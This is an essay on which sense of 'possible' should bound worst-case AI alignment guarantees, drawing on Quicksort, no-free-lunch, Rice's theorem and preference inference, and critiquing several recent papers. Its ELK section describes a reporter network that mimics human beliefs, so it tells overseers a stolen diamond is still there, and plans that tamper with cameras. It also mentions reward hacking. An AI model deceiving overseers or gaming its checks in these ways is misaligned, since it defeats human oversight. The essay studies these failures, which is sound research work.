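# Which sense of "possible" should define worst-case guarantees for AI alignment

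## What a worst-case guarantee covers, and the senses of possible

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want worst-case guarantees. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a system's loss (a number for how much harm it does) stays below a stated bound in every case of a stated set. An average-case guarantee is the weaker claim that the expected loss, or the probability of a failure, stays below a bound under a stated probability distribution over the cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups both under guaranteed safety by design, which includes systems certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

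People often state worst-case guarantees as claims about anything "possible". *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint arguing that machine learning can never produce perfectly safe AI, counts an agent as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophic harm on any possible input. How much there is to prove depends on what "possible" means, and the word has several meanings that cover different cases when applied to AI.

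A worst-case guarantee must limit the cases it covers. Suppose a programmer approximates the sine function by a polynomial, with a worst-case guarantee that the error is below 10⁻⁸ everywhere between 0 and 2π. Outside that interval the error can be arbitrarily large, because sine stays between −1 and 1 while any non-constant polynomial grows without limit. The programmer can fix this by first shifting each input back into the interval, since sine repeats every 2π. The guarantee then covers every finite 64-bit floating-point number.

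Then the user asks what happens if they mistype the number. The typed number doesn't determine which number the user meant, so the right answer might lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the program returns c, the error can reach 1 + |c|. The program with the smallest worst-case error over this larger set of cases is therefore a useless one that returns 0 for every input, with an error of at most 1.

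### The formula, and what happens when the set grows

Write W for the admissible set, meaning the set of cases that the guarantee covers. Write L(w) for the system's loss in case w, and ε for the bound. The guarantee is then

for every w in W, L(w) ≤ ε.

Now let W′ be a larger set that contains all of W. Any system that stays within the bound throughout W′ also does so throughout W, but a system that meets the bound on W may exceed it in a case that only W′ contains. Enlarging the admissible set therefore makes a guarantee stronger or leaves it unchanged, and it never increases the number of systems that satisfy it. The smallest bound that any system can achieve stays the same or rises, as it rose from 10⁻⁸ to 1 for the sine program.

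If W, the set of cases the guarantee covers, is empty, every system passes. If W contains a single case, the guarantee amounts to one successful test. W can also be so large that only a system that does nothing useful can pass, or no system can.

The guarantee also doesn't cover cases outside W, and the actual case may be one of them. If the probability that the actual case lies in W is p, then the loss stays within the bound with probability at least p. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) does this calculation for a system that acts over many steps. If the model of the world behind a proof is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at one in a million and n at a million, that lower bound is about 37 percent, even if the proof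 has no errors.

### What varies from case to case

A case w includes at least four things: the environment the system acts in, the model that training produces, the inputs the model receives, and the actions of any opponent. People who agree on the formula can still disagree about which of these may vary.

Yao's formal definition lets little vary besides the inputs. A policy is perfectly safe if the harm of its output is zero for every input in the input space, and the harm depends on the output alone. An instruction to open a valve would then count as equally harmful whether the tank behind it is full or empty. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes, so they also include the environment. A verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification for all inputs, relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.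 They grade world models by how much safety each would give. At Level 4, the model is a provably sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics. At Level 5, there is no model, and the specification must hold in "the entire set of all possible worlds". They don't say which sense of "possible" Level 5 uses, and the choice matters a good deal. Because nobody can model human beings both accurately and intelligibly, they suggest using a set of possible human behaviours and having the verifier check every one.

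The trained model can also vary, which is easy to overlook. Training starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, so one procedure can yield many different networks. A guarantee about a finished network only has to cover that network, but a guarantee about the training procedure has to cover every network it might return, and that set again depends on what "possible" means.

### Worst and average case in Quicksort

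Computer science courses usually illustrate such choices with Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. The program picks one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. If the pivots are near the median, each round roughly halves the length of the lists left to sort. If the program always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each round removes only the pivot, and sorting n items takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 comparisons, or about n²/2.

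Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Algorithms*, give the expected number of comparisons as about 2n ln n. For a million items that is about 2.8 × 10⁷, against 5 × 10¹¹ in the worst case. At 10⁸ comparisons a second, their figure for a home computer, the average run takes about a quarter of a second and the worst one nearly an hour and a half. Most runs are close to the average, since the standard deviation is around 650,000 comparisons, a little over 2 percent of the mean.

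An average needs a distribution, though. Tulane University's *Lecture quicksort* averages over all n! orders of the list, then notes that whether they are equally likely depends on the application. Lists that are already in order, for example, are common in practice. The usual remedy is for the program to shuffle the list before sorting it. The bound of about 2n ln n then holds for the expected number of comparisons on every list of distinct items. This guarantee is worst-case over inputs but average-case over the program's random choices. Quadratic time is still possible, but Sedgewick and Wayne consider it less likely than a lightning strike on the computer during the run.

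Even so, "every list" doesn't include everything an opponent could do. The sort function in the C programming language doesn't compare items itself; it calls a comparison function that the caller supplies. In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) wrote a comparison function that leaves the items' values undecided until it has to give an answer, then sets them so that the pivot is smaller than almost everything else. This forced one commercial version of the sort function to make n²/4 comparisons, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ for a million items. The method also works on versions that choose their pivots at random.

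This doesn't contradict the bound for shuffled lists. McIlroy's opponent is a rule for answering comparisons, and it responds to the program's random choices after they are made. Quicksort with a fresh shuffle would still be expected to sort the finished list quickly. A guarantee that covers every fixed input can therefore fail against an opponent who acts during the run, so W has to contain strategies as well as inputs to cover such opponents. AI systems face them routinely. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

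### Five senses of possible

Everyone agrees on what Quicksort's inputs are, but nobody has such a list for an AI system operating in the world, so a guarantee has to refer to "every possible case" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with ten sentences in which "cannot" is true for ten different reasons. For example, nothing can travel faster than light because of a law of nature, you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked, and Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence clears him. Five senses of "possible" matter for AI guarantees.

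A case is logically possible if someone can describe it without contradiction. Suppose an auditor tests a network under the code name Candidate 7 without knowing that the developer sells the same network as a home assistant. The sentence "Candidate 7 and the home assistant are different networks" is false, but it has no contradiction in its form, so it describes a logical possibility.

Metaphysical possibility is about how things could really have been, whether or not we can work that out by reasoning alone. On the usual view, Candidate 7 could not have been a different network from the home assistant, because they are the same network and nothing could have failed to be itself. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this kind of example famous. A substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold, however much it looked like gold, but it took empirical work to discover that gold's atomic number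 is 79.

Two data centres whose AI systems coordinate by faster-than-light signals are a fair example of something metaphysically possible but contrary to the laws of nature, provided that the laws could have been different. Most of the philosophers called contingentists think they could have been. Necessitarians disagree, because they hold that a property such as mass has its causal powers essentially. On their view, someone who imagines massive bodies breaking the law of gravitation has really imagined bodies with some other property ("schmass"), and nothing contrary to the laws of nature is metaphysically possible.

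A case is physically possible if it is consistent with the fundamental laws of physics, including the limits they set on computation. That excludes the faster data centres. It also excludes a system that chooses its actions by checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans one after another, since the observable universe doesn't have enough matter or time for that search. But it includes some extremely unlikely cases. For example, training starts from random weights, and no law of physics prevents those weights from happening to encode a capable agent with hostile goals.

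Something is nomologically possible if it is consistent with all the laws of nature, which here include the lawlike regularities of higher-level sciences, such as the science of learning. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on the training data. A plausible regularity is that this process builds complex skills only where the data exercise them. If this holds, it is nomologically impossible for a network trained only on photographs to contain an expert chess player, or for a hostile agent to arise by coincidence.

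Many philosophers use "physical" and "nomological" as synonyms. John Burgess, quoted at second hand in Clarke-Doane's *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility*, counts something as physically necessary if no alternative to it was possible while the laws of nature as a whole stayed fixed. Treating the two terms as synonyms is harmless for most purposes, but with AI it hides a difference, because the regularities of learning don't follow from physics with certainty. They may hold for nearly all starting weights and fail for a few, and the coincidental agent comes from those few. A guarantee that covers everything physically possible must cover that agent, while one that covers only the nomologically possible need not.

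The remaining sense, unlike the others, depends on what someone knows. A case is epistemically possible for a person or group if nothing they know rules it out. A customer who downloads a network may be unable to rule out that someone has planted a backdoor trigger, a rare input on which the modified network behaves differently from the original. The engineer who trained the network and kept it under lock may be able to rule this out, even though the weights are identical.

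The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy idealizes this notion by counting a claim as ruled out if unlimited reasoning from the agent's evidence would rule it out. For AI, this assumes away most of the difficulty, because a network's outputs follow from its weights and inputs by arithmetic. An unlimited reasoner with the weights would know what the network does on every input, but real developers have the weights and don't know this. It seems better to make the sense of "possible" depend on what people have actually worked out.

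### How the kinds nest

Leaving the epistemic kind aside, each kind lies inside the next:

nomological ⊆ physical ⊆ metaphysical ⊆ logical.

A guarantee for all logically possible cases would also cover the other three senses, by the argument about W and W′. Each narrower sense gives a weaker guarantee that more systems can satisfy. Physical possibility implies logical possibility, but the implication is reversed for necessity, because what holds in every logically possible case holds in every physically possible one.

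Philosophers dispute whether some of these senses of "possible" are strictly wider than the ones they include. Necessitarians hold that the laws of nature allow everything that is metaphysically possible. Kripke, David Lewis and Timothy Williamson treat metaphysical possibility as the widest real kind. Clarke-Doane answers that logical possibility is also objective and is much wider. In the sense used in standard modal logics, it is logically possible that someone had different parents, or that there are only finitely many primes. David Chalmers, by contrast, takes the logically and the metaphysically possible worlds to be the same. This seems to matter little for AI safety, because it is hard to think of a dangerous failure that is logically possible but metaphysically impossible, whereas many dangerous failures are possible in one of the narrower senses but not in the next.

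Epistemic possibility does not fit in the chain. It includes some impossible cases, since the auditor cannot yet rule out that Candidate 7 and the home assistant are different networks. It also excludes many possible cases, such as the network never having been trained. Reading the training logs can shrink the set of epistemically possible cases, but it does not affect the other four kinds of possibility.

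### Possible given what?

Most of these senses of "possible" can be defined relative to a body of statements T, such as the laws of biology. Something is possible relative to T if it is logically compatible with T, and necessary relative to T if it follows logically from T. In modal logic notation, where □ means "it is logically necessary that", p is necessary relative to T just when □(T → p). In *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality*, Leech (2015) traces this formula to Timothy Smiley and defends it as an account of natural necessity and, more generally, as a way to define other kinds of necessity.

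The formula also explains why the senses of "possible" are nested. If T contains no statements, the result is logical possibility. We can then add truths about what things essentially are, then the laws of physics, then the regularities of learning. Each addition rules out more cases and readmits none. T can also include particular facts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. A useful T will include such facts, and each one makes W smaller.

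The philosopher Kit Fine objected that necessity of this sort is too easy to get, because anything true is necessary relative to some body of truths, such as everything one happens to believe. Leech's example is "Argos necessity", which is necessity relative to the truths about items in the catalogue of a British retailer. She replies that a relative necessity gets its importance from the statements it is relative to, so the laws of nature matter more than the catalogue. That seems right, and it also applies to guarantees, where necessity that is too easy to get is a practical danger. A developer who puts "no user will enter any of the prompts on which the system fails" into T can prove that the system never fails.

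Every statement in T must be true. If one is false, the actual world is not among the cases compatible with T, so the guarantee does not cover it. The statements must also stay true once the system is running. Suppose a self-driving car completes a million miles of testing without an intervention. Inferring a failure rate below about one in a million miles assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Deploying the car would then make the assumption false. A fact that would become false under the system's own influence is a poor basis for an admissible set. Philosophers use a similar test to distinguish laws from accidental truths, asking whether a statement would still have held if circumstances had been different.

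### A prior has no edge until someone draws one

A realistic prior is a probability distribution over cases that matches how likely they are on present evidence. It doesn't by itself yield an admissible set, because it gives even very unlikely cases some weight. It does represent the view of many people who would rather not choose among kinds of possibility and would say that a guarantee should cover what is realistically likely.

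*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a prior of this open-ended sort, but bases it on simplicity rather than evidence about the actual world. The prior is a mixture over all environments that a certain broad class of programs can describe. An environment whose shortest description takes k bits has weight 2⁻ᵏ. No environment in the class has weight zero, so someone has to add a threshold to get a boundary. If the guarantee covers every environment with a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, W consists of those with descriptions of up to 100 bits. An environment that needs 101 bits is excluded, even though it is half as likely as one that needs 100.

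Using a threshold requires choosing both its value and what it applies to. Suppose a million cases are equally likely. A rule that drops every case with a probability below one in 100,000 drops all of them, so the guarantee covers nothing. The threshold could instead apply to the total probability, requiring W to contain, for example, 99.9 percent of it. W could then omit a thousand cases, but the prior gives no reason to choose any particular thousand.

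The kinds of possibility might be thresholds on a scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Kment holds that possibility comes in degrees and that each kind of necessity has its own cut-off. His scale measures how far the world would have to depart from how it actually is for something to be true, which is different from probability. A lottery ticket one digit away from the winning number could easily have won, even though its chance was one in millions. Anyone setting aside "far-fetched" failures of an AI system therefore has to say whether they mean failures that would take a large departure from how things are or ones with a low probability.

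## Covering every logically consistent case

The widest admissible set contains every logically possible case. The body of statements T is then empty, so a guarantee has no premise that could turn out to be false. It would still hold if researchers discovered a new training method or found a mistake in today's physics.

The problems are also precise enough for proofs. Researchers can start work without measuring anything, and they can settle a conjecture with a proof or a single counterexample. Impossibility proofs help too, because they often show which further premise researchers need. Some failures also leave nobody able to learn from them. Yao defends worst-case analysis partly by arguing that people must get existential risks right the first time, and partly by claiming that capable systems seek out edge cases.

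Some guarantees of this strength can be proved in one line. Suppose a neural network controls a pump, and the last line of the program replaces the network's output u with min(max(u, 0), 10). The program will never send the pump a command above 10 litres a minute, whatever the network is and whatever input arrives.

But that guarantee only concerns the output, and for any output, someone can consistently describe a world in which it causes a disaster. For example, a stranger might have set a bomb to go off if the pump stops. So if W contains every describable environment and L measures harm in the world, no system passes, including one that does nothing.

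### No free lunch

A learning system can't get around this by working out from data alone which environment it is in, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. In a common version, given in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), all learning algorithms have the same expected error, averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. The error has to be measured only on inputs whose labels the algorithm hasn't already received, since it could memorize the others.

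Suppose there are eight kinds of request, each either harmful or harmless, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. A developer gives a learner the correct labels for six of the kinds. Four labellings fit those six labels, because the other two kinds can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two labellings, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four labellings, half of its predictions are right.

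This result doesn't depend on the six labels or on how good the algorithm is. A learner that does the exact opposite of a sensible one on unseen requests also averages a half. More data doesn't help either, since with a million kinds of request and labels for all but ten, any learner still gets an average of five of those ten right.

The uniform average treats all 256 labellings as equally likely, so the labels of past requests carry no information about new ones. Hardly anyone believes that the world is like that, but a worst-case guarantee over all labellings has to hold for every labelling, however unlikely. For any learner that doesn't use randomness, one of the four remaining labellings makes it wrong on both unseen requests. Flipping a coin for each request gives an expected accuracy of one half in every labelling, and no learner can guarantee more.

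The theorem is about accuracy, but safety often requires less. A system that refuses every request whose label it doesn't know will never fulfil a harmful one, in any of the 256 labellings, but it will also refuse harmless ones. This approach also relies on refusal being safe, which is an assumption about the world that is false for a system halfway through landing a plane.

### How restricting the functions restores learning

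Now suppose the eight items are doses of a drug, numbered 0 to 7, and every dose from some unknown point upwards is harmful. Only nine labellings are left. If dose 3 is harmless and dose 4 is harmful, the other six labels follow. A learner that can choose which doses to ask about never needs more than four labels to work out the rest.

The usual measure of how much freedom a class of functions leaves is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every way. For dose thresholds it is 1. A threshold can label any single dose from 0 to 7 harmful or harmless, but no threshold labels dose 2 harmful and dose 5 harmless. If the harmful doses instead form an interval, the VC dimension is 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three doses must also contain the middle one. The class of all labellings of the eight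 doses has VC dimension 8.

When the VC dimension is a finite number d, a learner can return any function in the class that fits its examples. Up to a constant factor, it needs at most

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples to bring its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for every distribution of examples and for every function in the class that might be the correct one, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. When the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

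In the threshold case, suppose doses vary continuously and the learner treats every dose above the largest known harmless one as harmful. Its error rate exceeds 1 percent only if no example fell in the range just below the true threshold that contains 1 percent of cases. After 500 examples, the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

This guarantee is worst-case over thresholds and distributions but average-case over the sample. It also depends on the premise that harm never goes away as the dose increases, which is false for some substances. Too little vitamin A makes people ill, as does too much. Restricting the class of functions adds a statement about the world to T, so the guarantee no longer covers every logically possible case.

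### Rice's theorem

Even if a developer writes down a precise definition of harmful output instead of trying to learn what is safe, Rice's theorem limits how well anyone can check programs against that definition. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property.

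The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when run on x. Given P and x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then outputs something harmful. Q is harmful if P stops, and harmless if P runs forever, because then Q never outputs anything. We could therefore use a perfect test for harmlessness to decide whether any program stops on any input, which is impossible.

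Developers can still prove particular programs safe. Rice's theorem rules out a single test that is right about all programs, but a guarantee only needs a proof about one program, and the pump controller has such a proof. The developer can also use a test that sometimes returns "don't know", and only deploy programs that pass. Compilers for many languages already work like this. They reject some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite them.

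This reply seems right to me about the theorem, but the developer still has to find a program that is both useful and provable.

Trained networks rarely come with such a proof. A network of fixed size always stops, and a developer could in principle try every input, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try in practice.

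### Behaviour does not determine preferences

Many proposals for alignment have an AI system infer people's preferences from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a system that knows how a person would act in every situation can't determine what the person wants from that knowledge alone.

One model describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for how to act). The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits π, because one planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

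Without further assumptions, the system can't limit the damage much either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. By this theorem, for any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose the system must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever action is better, and no other policy guarantees less.

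The usual way out of a no-free-lunch result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Consider someone who sets an alarm for six every evening and goes back to sleep every morning. Most people would say that they want to get up early but are weak-willed. Three degenerate explanations fit their behaviour just as well, including everything they say about it:

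- They want nothing. The reward is always 0, and the planner returns their policy regardless.
- They are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They are perfectly anti-rational. The reward is −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

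All three are about as simple as an explanation can be, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying p to R yields the policy in one short step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. In a talk about the result, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as typical of the simplest explanations.

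The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, citing the amount of detail in human biases and disagreements between cultures about what is rational. But another part of the result doesn't need the conjecture. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. This pair has the opposite preferences and nearly the same complexity.

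The word "nearly" could matter if we use a prior. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit makes the reversed preferences about a million times less likely. A worst-case guarantee over all pairs that fit must still cover those reversed preferences.

Physicists face a similar ambiguity when two theories make identical predictions, but they can ignore it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that either theory will do for making predictions, and that no data will ever change their relative probability. The ambiguity matters for preferences because the system acts on R, and two explanations that fit everything a person does can imply completely different ways to help them.

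With added assumptions about people, their behaviour does determine their preferences. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. This rules out the anti-rational planners, but it is too strong, because people also make systematic mistakes. It implies, for example, that someone who ignores the alarm every morning prefers to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for weaker "normative assumptions" that leave room for biases. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences.

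The result depends on letting the planner be any function, so a smaller admissible set escapes it only if that set excludes some planners. Restricting W to what physics allows wouldn't be enough, because the rival pairs describe the same physical behaviour. Facts about the brain might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is low, because she wants him to win. Both algorithms lead her to call, but they show different aims. This assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain.

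### The Alignment Trap

The computational argument is the most solid of the five "pillars of impossibility" in Yao's preprint. Yao assumes that an AI architecture can implement any Boolean function on m-bit inputs, and proves that checking such a system for perfect safety is coNP-complete. This is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of its variables, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

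The proof turns a formula with m variables into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true. If the formula is ever false, the policy is unsafe on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so the problem stays equally hard even if the checker tolerates an error rate below 2⁻ᵐ.

As with Rice's theorem, the hardness result applies to a checker that must handle every policy the architecture can express. It doesn't apply to a developer who builds one policy along with its proof, or to one who accepts a realistic error rate. The hard region lies below an error tolerance of 2⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as m grows and is already less than one in a billion at m = 30. Yao is therefore wrong to place a tolerance of one in a billion inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Random testing can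 check tolerances above the threshold. If 4.6 billion randomly drawn inputs all pass, the developer can be 99 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. This is an average-case guarantee, and it holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from.

Yao's geometric pillar is a theorem that robustly safe networks have measure zero, i.e. they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. The proof fails because it defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. If a network's margin is strictly greater than ε, then by continuity all networks with sufficiently similar weights are also safe, and together they have positive volume. Yao's own experiment fits this better than the theorem, since 0.372 percent of 50,000 random linear policies met the safety threshold. Two further theorems,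 on training paths and on learning from finite data, assume that the safe set has measure zero, so they are unsupported too.

Another theorem puts the fraction of safe policies at 2 to the power −2ᵐ, which is one in 65,536 for m = 4. Yao gets this figure by assuming that exactly one function is safe. If safety fixed the output on only one of the sixteen inputs, half of all functions would be safe. The calculation also counts every function equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, so it is little help in predicting which functions training produces.

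### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

Even perfectly rational agents may need a lot of communication to agree on what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced a model of how much they need, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) develops it further. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns each of D states of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for every objective, any two of them have expected values within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. In the basic version, they have unlimited computing power and noiseless communication, but they may start with different priors.

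Nayebi proves that there exist objectives and priors for which every protocol needs on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of about 0.001, this comes to a million bits, ignoring a constant factor, which is less than a typical photograph. The bound only becomes prohibitive if M is enormous, for example if each of 2¹⁰⁰ states needs its own objective. For a narrower class of protocols the bound also contains a term M N² D ν, where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

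Agents with limited computing power can do much worse. Nayebi constructs a case in which agents learn about one another's priors by sampling. The priors differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, and the agents need on the order of eᴰ samples to prepare. With 100 states, that is more than 10⁴³ samples. The theorem shows that sampling misses a sufficiently rare event in some cases. This is weaker than Nayebi's conclusion that reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Nayebi also calculates an upper bound for one protocol, under which two agents might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to reach even loose agreement. A faster protocol may exist.

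Nayebi's theorems prove that hard cases exist. Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That holds for the constructed cases, but the theorems don't show that the objectives people care about resemble them. The model assumes ideal agents but a worst-case task. A smaller admissible set avoids the bounds, and Nayebi recommends finding one by agreeing on fewer objectives and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety.

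### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar objects to claims that a system is generally intelligent, or safe, that don't specify which tasks it will face. Majumdar's central theorem is that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest expected score over all probability distributions equals its score on its worst task, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks can guarantee only 0.1. Adding one impossible task lowers the guarantee to 0, which is why Majumdar rejects worst-case definitions of general intelligence.

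Here the work is done by "for all distributions", and Majumdar names the escape: specify a distribution, or restrict the set of distributions.

Some of the other theorems prove less than Majumdar concludes from them. One concerns an agent that may fail on up to a fraction δ of tasks. Majumdar reads it as showing that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can break the agent's guarantee, but the proof needs a change larger than δ. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the agent currently fails on 2 percent. A change that moves at most 3 percent of the probability can't push the failure rate over the limit, so the guarantee survives every small enough change. A theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap because its proof works only if the agent is allowed no failures.

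Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify general intelligence, but applies the theorem to agents with limited time and memory. The theorem is about the class of all programs, including those that run forever. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on every task and compute its score.

Modest alignment guarantees can hold for every distribution, so Majumdar's conclusion that alignment guarantees can't be independent of the distribution is too strong. The worst-task theorem allows such a guarantee whenever the worst score is good enough. For example, the pump controller never commands a flow above 10 litres a minute under any distribution of inputs.

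## Covering everything the laws of physics allow

Restricting W to what physics allows removes any learner, opponent or auditor that needs more computation than a physical machine could do. W still includes the bomb that goes off when the pump stops, because wiring a bomb to a pump breaks no law of nature.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, built a research method on roughly this rule. In the ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) test training methods against imagined AI systems that work in simple ways. They defend one such test case by saying that it "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible". A training method is not allowed to fail on a case if an AI system could work that way, however unlikely.

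### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the diamond on camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a network called the predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, a model trained on human judgements rates the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest.

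Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that gets past all of them. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one has gone, it must somehow represent what happened to the real one. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second output, called the reporter, to the network to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the reporter to answer with the information the predictor has.

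The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in situations they can't follow. The test case shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given some observations, it can calculate the probability of each value of each variable. Suppose people reason with a Bayes net too, but one with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

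Two different reporters could then do well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If training consists of 10,000 questions that people answer correctly, both reporters get them all right. When a later plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people had mislabelled 50 of the training questions, the human simulator would have scored higher, because it would have reproduced their mistakes.

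### Builder and breaker

ARC treats the search for a better training method as a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a case in which the method produces a bad reporter. The builder can answer that the case is inconsistent, or that training would still find the honest reporter. If neither answer works, the builder needs a new method.

For example, the builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training.

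The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but checks for all hundred flaws. The physical rule limits the breaker here. Perfect inference in a large Bayes net would take far too much computation, so the reporter can only do the best inference it can with the computation available. That is enough, because this reporter misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor misses them too, and then the direct translator would also answer wrongly. But the reporter will not reveal an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

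The builder next proposes giving people AI assistants that extend their understanding. The breaker answers that gradient descent might acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any explanation process people can follow. This counts as a failure because ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the unsafe system. The builder can also search directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that most improve its predictions, but the best net might have no variable for diamonds, and then nobody would know how to label anything with it. ARC calls the problem of matching up the concepts in two such nets ontology identification.

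Checking the reporter's answers for consistency doesn't clearly help either. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the work needed to tell a consistent false story depends mostly on how complicated the human's model is. Honest translation takes more work as the predictor gets more complicated, so for a complicated enough predictor, the false story might take less work. They say this argument is far from conclusive.

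### Why ARC chose the worst case

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also expect research on the worst case to go faster, because a researcher can try many methods on paper in the time one experiment takes, and can use test cases much simpler than a real network.

These are good reasons to look for a method that survives every case, but failing in one case is only weak evidence that a method won't be useful in practice. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center accepted that its counterexamples might never come up in practice. On its home page, it now asks only for a "plausible story" of how an algorithm fails, and concedes that its approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

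### ELK by 2026

In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Most of the proposals explored approaches that the center's researchers had already considered, and the researchers grouped them by the counterexample that defeated them.

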